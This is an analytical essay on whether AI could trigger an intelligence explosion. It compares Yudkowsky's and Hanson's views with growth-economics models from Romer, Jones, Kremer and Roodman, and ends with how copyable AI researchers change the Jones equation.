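Yudkowsky's picture applies to a different kind of loop, in which each improvement triggers one more and nothing else keeps the process going. Such a loop soon stops if each gain is much smaller than the last, as happened with the compiler. But an AI that works on itself year after year doesn't depend on its last success to trigger the next, so it can keep making progress even as each step gets harder.

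He may also have meant something weaker. In "Hard Takeoff", another chapter of the debate book, he described an AI that needed fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind, and he counted it as flatlined. By that standard, "flatline" includes any progress too slow to interest people, and the claim is only that machines are unlikely to improve at a human pace. That is more plausible, since computers and people work on such different timescales. But whether it holds depends on how fast the AI is at the start, which closing the loop doesn't determine.

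*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* qualifies the explosive case by considering generation time, the time each round of improvement takes. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a laboratory trains one model, uses it, and trains the next. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be much faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time. This limit doesn't support the gradualist view, because growth could still be fast enough to leave everyone behind.

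### The 2013 report

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky softened the claim to "bottleneck or breakthrough". He allowed for minds that improve slowly and steadily, although he expected few of them and thought they would be moving toward the explosive region. He also stopped arguing about what "recursion" means and asked instead how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself.

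Yudkowsky began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Rods that absorb neutrons held the reaction back. As Fermi had one pulled out in steps, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time. After the last step, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood the physics and could stop the reaction in time. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood minds well enough to do the same with an AI.

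He described three outcomes for AI:

- If k is below 1, there is a "fizzle". Most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step, so an AI soon gets almost nothing from working on itself.
- If k is slightly above 1, there is "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
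- If k is well above 1 and each round is short, there is an explosion.

He cared about short rounds because small gains compound quickly. An investment that grows 0.1% an hour multiplies more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than an investment that grows 100-fold in the same time. He therefore expected an AI to rewrite its code or rent more computers before it considered building chip factories.

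### What the evidence could show

Gradualists and their critics drew different lessons from history, and Yudkowsky wanted a way to choose between them. Hanson favoured what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a new case from the record of similar ones and ignoring the details that make it look special. For example, people who recall when they finished last year's Christmas shopping predict when they will finish this year's more accurately than people who plan it in detail. Yudkowsky accepted this method for shopping, but objected that everyone compares AI with different past cases and gets a different answer.

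Yudkowsky based his argument on one by the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976 Lucas pointed out that an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the American central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed what they expected. A pattern in past data may break when somebody changes the conditions that produced it. Yudkowsky applied this point to Moore's Law. He argued that chips improve because engineers work on them, not simply because time passes. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would get through about 2,400 years of thinking in 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

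This is a good argument against simply extending a curve, but it doesn't show how far the curve would bend. To address that, Yudkowsky reviewed a long list of evidence, which points in several directions. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in its rating. But Deep Rybka 3 scored about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power, so better methods had made up for much less hardware. Intel put exponentially more money and labor into each generation of chips, yet the chips' power grew even faster. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases, and that one needs a causal model that fits them all.

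He relied most on human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements were not becoming vastly harder. He also argued from the size of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, a more efficient brain would have evolved to be smaller and do the same work with less energy. Instead, the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better mental procedures made a larger brain more valuable.

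The fossils are evidence against the fizzle, at least up to the human level, but they are weaker evidence about an explosion. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and hunting or getting along with neighbours may improve steadily while the ability to design minds does not. Selection also acted from outside, without any ancestor having to work out the improvements. Yudkowsky acknowledged some of these problems. An engineer's difficulties need not resemble evolution's, and selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger along the way. The sample is also biased, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers.

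He left several questions open, including how capable an AI must be before its improvements sustain themselves and how much slow physical experiments would delay fast thinkers. He hoped that people on each side would write down their growth curves exactly, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. He gave no numerical estimate of k and admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

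### Proportional gains and the crossover

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the premise missing from Good's argument, implies that if people can build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, that AI can build one 10% more intelligent again, and the fiftieth generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. Naam's series, which rose from 2 to 2.8 and then 3.4, does not satisfy this premise, because the first step is a gain of 41% and the second only 19%. But the premise leaves open how long each generation takes. If every generation takes the same time, intelligence grows exponentially at a constant rate. The growth rate increases only if the generations become shorter or the percentage gains larger.

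In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom called the point when the system begins to supply most of it the "crossover". After that, anything that makes the system more capable also increases the effort that goes into improving it.

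Whether crossing that point produces an explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential, and if it falls, the growth rate rises. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, p is 0.5 and the growth rate declines, even though the system is doing all the work. Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. For example, a system might lack only one insight, or a lot of unused hardware might be available to it. He had no measurements to show how likely these possibilities were.

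The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary thing to predict, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had given strong enough evidence for it. He argued that good ideas tend to become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physics limits what hardware can do. He added that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

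The last objection is the easiest to answer, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially. Yudkowsky's comparison of Deep Rybka with Deep Blue also helps answer the objection, since a self-improving AI would look for better methods as well as more hardware.

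Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find is more difficult to dismiss. Intel got its steady doublings by hiring more and more people, and a change of scale doesn't reduce the number needed. An AI that supplied its own researchers might be able to keep up, but only if it produced better researchers faster than the problems got harder. Evidence from chess ratings and fossil skulls can't show whether it would.

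## Does economic growth already feed on itself?

The gradualists took much of their evidence from whole economies, which have used their own inventions to invent more for centuries without runaway growth. According to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, by the Stanford economist Jones, American income per person grew by an average of 2.03% a year from 1870 to 2007, and by 1.82% a year between 1973 and 1995. The telephone, the computer and the internet all made research easier over the longer period, yet the growth rate hardly changed. Growth economists' explanation for this supports only part of the gradualists' argument.

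### Why ideas differ from goods

Older theories of growth treated new technology as coming from outside the economy. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated it as endogenous, meaning that it arises within the economy, because firms develop it in the hope of profit. He won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for this line of work.

Romer began with the difference between rival and nonrival goods. A computer is rival because only one person can use it at a time. Skills are rival too, because teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. The code of a spreadsheet program is nonrival because, once it is written, a million people can use it at the same time.

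In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. If it builds a second factory and hires twice as many workers, it makes twice as much storage without redesigning the drive. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, it would make three times the original amount. Doubling everything, including ideas, more than doubles output. This is why more researchers can make everybody richer, whereas a fixed number of computers has to be shared.

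Ideas also help people find further ideas. A patent stops other firms from making an invention, but it doesn't stop their engineers from reading the patent and learning from it. Romer assumed that everyone in research can use all existing knowledge, so an engineer today achieves more than one with the same schooling a century ago. With A for technology and L for research labor, his equation is:

dA/dt = δLA

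The constant δ is the productivity of researchers. If the number of researchers stays the same, this is the formula dA/dt = cA^p with p equal to exactly 1, so technology grows exponentially. Romer acknowledged that he had chosen this value, calling unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result" of his model. He wrote that one could not determine from theory whether research opportunities were running out, but at the time he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

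### Jones's objection

In Romer's equation the growth rate of technology is δL, where L is the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that nothing like this had happened in the industrial countries. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. By Romer's equation, growth should have risen from 2% a year to more than 10%, but it had not risen.

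Jones kept Romer's account of where ideas come from and changed the equation to:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its discoveries, because many of them work on the same things.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Past discoveries give researchers better tools and knowledge but also use up the easy finds, and β reflects the net effect. If β is zero, as in Romer's equation, each researcher's additions grow in proportion to existing technology, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher still adds more than before, but the additions shrink as a percentage of existing technology. If β is exactly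 1, the two effects cancel, and each researcher adds the same amount as before. If β is above 1, each researcher adds less than before. With labor fixed, p is 1 − β, so technology's percentage growth rate can rise by itself only if β is negative.

To find the rate at which technology can grow steadily, divide both sides of the equation by A:

growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research labor grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives:

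g = λn/β

If technology grows faster than this for a while, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the opposite happens. The growth rate therefore moves toward λn/β. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because firms produce the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the theory usually takes as given.

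The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/β. In steady growth, each doubling of the research workforce leads to r doublings of technology. Assuming that λ is 1, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts β at about 3 for the American economy and about 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips. That makes r about a third for the economy and about five for chips. Research labor that grows by 6% a year therefore gives the economy technological growth of 2% a year, while labor growth of 7% a year is enough for chip density to grow by 35% a year, which is Moore's Law.

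If research labor stops growing, the growth rate after t years is g₀/(1 + βg₀t), where g₀ is the rate at the start:

| Years after labor stops growing | Whole economy (β = 3) | Chip density (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 35% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 20.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 4.4% |

As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, a constant workforce in Jones's equation rules out even exponential growth. Technology never stops improving, but after a century it is only 1.9 times as good as at the start, whereas steady growth of 2% a year would have made it seven times as good.

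Some growth theorists don't accept that conclusion and explain the same history by the growing variety of products. If twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, each product improves no faster than before, so the extra researchers don't raise the growth rate. On that view, a constant research workforce could sustain a constant growth rate, as long as the variety of products stopped growing too. One way to decide between the explanations is to look at a single product, where the researchers aren't spread across a growing variety.

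### How much harder have ideas become?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied single products, firms and the whole American economy. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, then compared that number with the yearly percentage improvement in the product. If β were zero, the two would rise and fall together.

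| Case | Yearly improvement | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, since the early 1970s | Steady at about 35% | More than 18 times as large |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, since the 1960s | Roughly steady | From a few times to more than 20 times as large, depending on the crop and on which research one counts |
| Productivity of the American economy, since the 1930s | Steady or falling | More than 20 times as large |

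Across the whole economy, research effort rose while productivity growth fell somewhat, so the improvement per researcher dropped by a factor of about 41. The economy's β of 3 means that each doubling of productivity makes the next eight times as hard. Chips, Naam's example, are the most useful case for the argument about AI. Chip density doubled about 20 times in four decades while the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling made the next about 15% harder. That 15% already includes whatever help the engineers got from faster computers.

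The economist Brad DeLong found the word "harder" odd. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he pointed out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore adds 32 million times as much density as the first, and he was not surprised that it would take 25 times as many researchers, his figure for the rise in research effort. He asked why anyone should expect exponential growth.

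DeLong is right that each chip researcher now adds far more transistors than one did in 1971. In the formula, p for chips is 0.8, well above zero, so Naam and Tyler were right that the industry feeds on its own products. But acceleration requires p to be above 1, and changing the units wouldn't raise it past that. If we counted transistors along the edge of a chip instead of over its area, β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and p would still be below 1. For the whole economy, p is about −2, which means that past discoveries have, on balance, made even an improvement of the same absolute size harder to achieve, despite better tools.

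Research productivity has also declined outside the cases Bloom and colleagues chose. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* adds complementary evidence from other papers, and Böeing and Hünermund found similar results when they applied the same method outside the United States, according to the blog Nintil. The evidence is weaker on why research has become less productive. Rising effort without rising growth is consistent with a high β and little duplication, or a lower β and a lot of duplication, so these figures determine the ratio λ/β better than either exponent alone. Yudkowsky blamed social factors for the falling returns to science, and the totals can't rule that out. But bad scientific institutions seem unlikely to explain most of the decline in chip research, where a few competing firms had strong reasons to avoid waste.

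### Where the extra researchers came from

If Jones is right, growth has stayed steady only because the number of researchers kept rising. Jones (2002) found that the share of American workers doing research rose from about 0.25% in 1950 to more than 0.75% in 1993. Workers also became better educated, as the share of American adults who had finished high school rose from less than 25% in 1940 to more than 80% by 1993.

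Jones's 2021 paper attributes only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, better use of people's talents, and a rising share of the world's workers doing research. Schooling and the share of workers in research can't rise forever, because no country can send more than all its children to school or put more than all its workers into research. If everything but population growth ran out, a growth rate of 2% would fall to about 0.4%.

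Jones finds that using better researchers in place of more researchers doesn't produce compounding gains when the researchers are people. This substitution is close to Yudkowsky's idea of improving the mind that does the work. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, someone with 20 years of education is much more productive than someone with none, but the next generation, with the same 20 years, is no better than the last. For quality to grow exponentially, a child whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

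People reproduce in proportion to their number. If each generation is a fixed percentage larger than the last, the number of potential researchers grows exponentially, even if the researchers themselves don't improve. For most of history, population growth depended on better technology.

### When more ideas meant more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled that history using two main assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something everyone can use, so a population twice as large has twice as many inventors. The second is that technology limits how many people the land can feed. When someone invents a better plough, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to where it was. The larger population then produces new inventions faster.

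In the simplest version of Kremer's model, the growth rate of population P is proportional to P, so dP/dt = cP². This has the same form as the growth formula with an exponent of 2. Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers, who ran on the chips they were designing, also had an exponent of 2. He used their runaway loop as a contrast to human history, but it resembles Kremer's account of that history. The difference is that people added brains instead of speeding them up, and needed about twenty years to raise each new one.

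Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population going back a million years. Each growth rate in this selection from his data is the average until the next estimate:

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
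| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across the whole series, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The fit is loose in places, since the 7 million people alive in 4000 BC were multiplying slightly faster than the 170 million alive at the time of Augustus. The earliest figures also come from archaeology. But Kremer got nearly the same result when he used only the figures after 200 BC, which rest partly on Roman and Chinese censuses.

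Technology might also have sped up by itself, with population following. Kremer calculated that p would then have to be about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so with p at 4 its growth rate would have risen eightfold, which did not happen. He also supports the view that population drives technology by comparing societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change.

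Ideas could not travel between those isolated societies, and the larger ones pulled ahead, which bears on whether one project could outrun the rest of the world. Growth economists usually assume that ideas do spread. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. Romer likewise assumed that every researcher has access to all knowledge. These assumptions fit the gradualists' claim that feedback works about as well outside the leading project as inside it, but as assumptions they aren't evidence for it.

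If ideas get harder to find, Kremer's loop weakens but doesn't necessarily stop. Suppose β was 3 throughout history, as in modern America. Each doubling of technology would then have made the next eight times as hard. If land accounts for a third of output, the same doubling would also have let the land feed eight times as many people. These effects would have cancelled, and the population would have grown at a constant exponential rate. Kremer considered a third a generous estimate of land's share. With a smaller share, each improvement would have fed more people, and growth would have accelerated. The acceleration in his data suggests that land's share was below a third or that ideas were once easier to find.

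### How the loop broke

The loop eventually weakened because people became richer. Populations can only grow so fast, and by the nineteenth century technology was improving too quickly for population growth to keep up. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% a year to about 2% by the end of that century. Above a certain level of income, parents began to have fewer children. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists, including higher wages, which meant parents gave up more income to spend time raising children, longer education, and better-paid work for women.

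In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with a rising growth rate to past world population figures. They calculated, in what Kremer presumed was a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In Kremer's figures, population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined.

Fertility in rich countries has since fallen below replacement level. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones considers what happens if the world's population shrinks instead of levelling off. In standard growth models, living standards then stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. Richer societies would have better tools than any before them but fewer people to use them for research.

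The gradualists were right that economies improve themselves, but the steady growth of the past 150 years is weaker evidence for their argument than it seems. Hanson took that growth as a sign that one more loop of improvement would make little difference. For most of that period, however, better technology helped researchers but no longer produced more of them. Firms and governments had to find extra researchers by sending more people to university and moving workers out of other jobs. Earlier, when technology did produce more inventors, growth accelerated for thousands of years.

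AI that can do research would restore the missing link between better technology and more researchers, because a company could turn the first directly into the second. Growth might still not accelerate, since ideas would keep getting harder to find. But the last century and a half can't show that such a loop would settle into steady growth.

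## Did gradualists expect growth to stay slow?

Hanson, the best-known gradualist, did not expect the steady growth of the past 150 years to last. Ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky, he forecast that the world economy might jump to a far higher growth rate within decades. In later versions of the forecast, the economy would then double every few weeks. He expected the economy as a whole to speed up, rather than one machine in a laboratory.

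Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. Hanson started from DeLong's estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces. For most of history, DeLong had inferred these from population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the figures for the earliest dates with two more recent population estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. He then fitted three exponential curves to the resulting 54 data points. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains, known from fossils, as an earlier mode.

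| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the mode before | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | AD 2020 |

The 6.3 years in the last row is the doubling time the economy would reach once industry had fully taken over. When Hanson wrote, world product was doubling about every 15 years. His formula for joining the curves allows each changeover to be sudden or gradual. Farming replaced hunting quickly, as one would expect, because they competed for the same land. Industry and farming helped each other, so that changeover was slow, and by his estimate it was only half complete in 2020.

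Hanson pictured a new growth mode as a small sector that grows quickly inside the old economy. Most such sectors slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy, but very rarely one changes the economy so much that the rest speeds up to match it. His example was science, in which the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At that time, the world economy still took around a century to double. He thought this weakly suggested that the new way of spreading knowledge distinguished the industrial economy from earlier ones.

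### From years to weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the earlier speedups of 246 and 144 gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, which makes it about 67 million times as large.

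Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on which curve he chose. He had also tried adding four exponentials together, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. That version has an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and it gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. By the same method, the next doubling time could be anything from less than three weeks to four years. Hanson preferred the first version partly because he couldn't say what the 58-year mode was.

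Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the fit. His short June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he put the ratio between successive modes at 150 to 300. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he put it at 60 to 250 and predicted that an economy that doubled every 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". The arithmetic is wrong, since dividing 15 years by those ratios gives about three weeks to three months. His range is closer to what the same ratios give for the older doubling time of 6.3 years.

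He was less sure about the date. The economy doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so a new mode of growth seemed overdue. If the industrial mode instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the change should come by around 2075.

### What could start a new mode

In the same article, Hanson explains why he thought machines could bring this about. He argued that improving a single part of the economy can't greatly speed up the whole. Even very advanced nanotechnology would only reduce the capital cost of manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of American output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he suggested looking for an innovation that replaces or greatly improves human labor.

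He thought the most likely candidate was brain emulation. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to identify each part of every cell, then run a model of all those parts on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands. Machines had been replacing workers for centuries without an explosion in growth, because they could take over only some tasks at a time. An emulation would be about as good as a person at nearly everything, so once it was slightly cheaper than a person, it could take over a huge number of jobs at once.

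Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then speed up:

- Factories can make computers much faster than parents and schools can produce workers. He thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a worker would fall just as fast.
- A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them, so computers would improve faster than before.

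The third is a feedback loop like Kremer's loop between population and technology, except that computers, rather than children, add to the population. Hanson added that his forecast required only that the machines do most mental work as well as people do, regardless of how quickly they became more intelligent. He expected rapid change to come from a much larger number of ordinary minds, rather than from better minds as Yudkowsky did.

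### Why the gains might spread

In June 2008, Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* addressed the fear that "an AI in some basement" might take over the world within weeks. He thought that first movers had gained less with each earlier change of growth mode. Humans completely displaced their rivals, but Britain, which began the Industrial Revolution, did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a good deal on everyone else.

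Hanson suggested three causes. One is that each doubling of the economy now spans fewer generations. If a generation is 25 years, one doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting, 36 under farming and less than one under industry. A lead that lasts for one doubling therefore gives the leaders' descendants less time to outbreed everyone else. Another is that people have become better at sharing information. An early human tribe with a useful genetic change could pass it on only by having more children, but a manufacturer can copy a rival's machine. The third is that economies depend on one another more than they used to, and it is harder to displace a group that is also one's supplier or customer.

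Hanson admitted that the first trend depends on how long a generation lasts. This is a serious weakness if the workers are software. If copying one takes an hour, an economy that doubles every two weeks could fit 336 generations into each doubling, far more than under farming or industry. He thought the other two trends were more robust. One reader of the post disagreed about information, because rivals can take a machine apart to see how it works but can't easily do that with code that stays on its owner's server.

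Hanson did not expect equality either. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article he predicted "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects" in the choice of which people to copy, since investors would make very many copies of a few productive workers. This would concentrate work among a few kinds of mind, but many competing companies could still own the copies.

### How good is the method?

The forecast rests on at most three changes of mode. Identifying the first requires comparing animal brain size with human output, which Hanson conceded are not directly comparable. Without it, only two remain. Brian Holtz, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that two events can't establish a law. Ege Erdil replied that nobody is entitled to assume that present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast of such changes needs some kind of model.

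One can test Hanson's method on the past. A forecaster in 1700 who knew the first two ratios in the table, 152 and 246, would have divided farming's 909 years by them and predicted an economy that doubled every four to six years. The economy of Hanson's time doubled about every 15 years. The forecast would have been roughly three times too fast, but much closer than a forecast that each doubling would still take nine centuries.

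Hanson ran a different test, using only the data up to 1900. His preferred version predicted that the economy would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. The estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed, but the halfway point moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates. Industry was well under way by 1900, so this test doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it.

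During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky asked why the changes had happened, why they had resembled one another and whether the same causes still applied. He pointed out that house prices had also risen for a long time before they fell. Hanson answered that he saw a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

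### One curve instead of three

The main rival to Hanson's modes is a single curve that accelerates all the time. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted one to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know how much the future might differ from the present. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

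growth rate of y = s·y^B

This is the formula dA/dt = cA^p with output in place of technology, s in place of c and 1 + B in place of p. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he estimated B at 0.55. That makes p 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

Roodman added random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift everything afterward. Most of the historical figures then fell close to the middle of the model's predicted range. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. He did not take this literally, because new inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output, and growth may use up the natural resources it needs. He concluded that the world economy is less stable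 than the last two centuries suggest, and that it might surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

He also checked whether the Industrial Revolution was ordinary variation around the growth trend. Using only data up to 1700, the model gave about a 5% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he included the earlier growth. This is evidence for a real break in the trend, as Hanson believed.

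Recent growth is a problem for both. In Roodman's data, the economy has grown more slowly since 1990 than his curve predicts. Hanson's preferred version implies growth of about 5.5% a year at the halfway point in 2020, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years, but Roodman's figures show that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. A later report from Open Philanthropy attributes the lack of acceleration to the change in family size that broke Kremer's loop.

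The older data are less reliable than either fit suggests. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and thought that a single jump then fitted the data at least as well. Garfinkel was mainly criticising the idea of one smooth curve, but his doubts also affect Hanson, because DeLong and Kremer took their figures for the farming era from the same source. If nobody knows how fast farming societies grew, the ratios of 246 and 144 are also guesses.

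The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the single curve in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but pointed out that growth plainly kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that three exponentials fit that period very badly. Three exponentials also have more adjustable numbers, so they should fit better. This difference weakens a comparison in Hanson's paper, where a simple accelerating curve had an average error of 10%, because Hanson's own version of the exponential model had eight numbers to adjust and the simple curve had at most three.

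Newer work questions whether steady doubling is normal even within an era. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. Those amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods. Productivity is only one part of total output, so this doesn't directly refute Hanson's modes. But it suggests that growth slows in percentage terms between rare jumps, which are the part of his account that his forecast depends on most.

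None of this supports a doubling time of two weeks in particular. The evidence that growth rates have changed greatly is much better than the evidence for any rule about how much they change.

### Fast for everyone, or for one project?

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on speed than the word "gradualist" implies. Hanson wrote in the 2008 article that if the next change was as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Yudkowsky's argument also allowed for a two-year takeoff, so they mainly disagreed about whether a single project could grow that fast while the rest of the world did not.

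Hanson's forecast makes that harder to rule out, because a short lead makes a much bigger difference in a fast economy. If two firms double every 15 years and one is three months ahead, the leader is about 1% larger. If they double every two weeks, the same lead makes it about 90 times as large. In his argument about generations, Hanson assumed that a lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, so rivals would catch up in days where they once needed years. They might, if software workers did the copying, but his evidence came from economies in which people had years to learn what their competitors were doing.

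## What changes when researchers can be copied?

Skills, in Romer's terms, are rival, since each person has to learn them separately. To double its engineering staff, a company must find the people, outbid other employers for them and wait while they learn the job. A trained AI model's skills, by contrast, are stored in a file that can be copied. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, pointed out that training one very intelligent machine would cost a great deal, but training the next would cost very little because its owners could copy the contents of the first one's memory. The number of copies a developer can run is limited only by its chips, which are still rival.

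A developer can run more copies of an AI researcher by buying more chips or by improving the software so that each copy needs less computation. When the developer halves the computation its model needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then look for the next halving. Ordinary firms can't multiply their researchers this way. Intel, for example, does not gain engineers by designing a better chip. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper chips also lower prices, so better software explains only part of this fall.

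### Copies in the Jones equation

The Jones equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), takes research labor L as given from outside. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Labor is then the inference compute, K, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = K·A

Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(K·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δK^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the developer buys no more chips, δK^λ is a constant, c, and the formula becomes dA/dt = cA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β. With a human workforce of fixed size, p was 1 − β, so any positive β ruled out acceleration.

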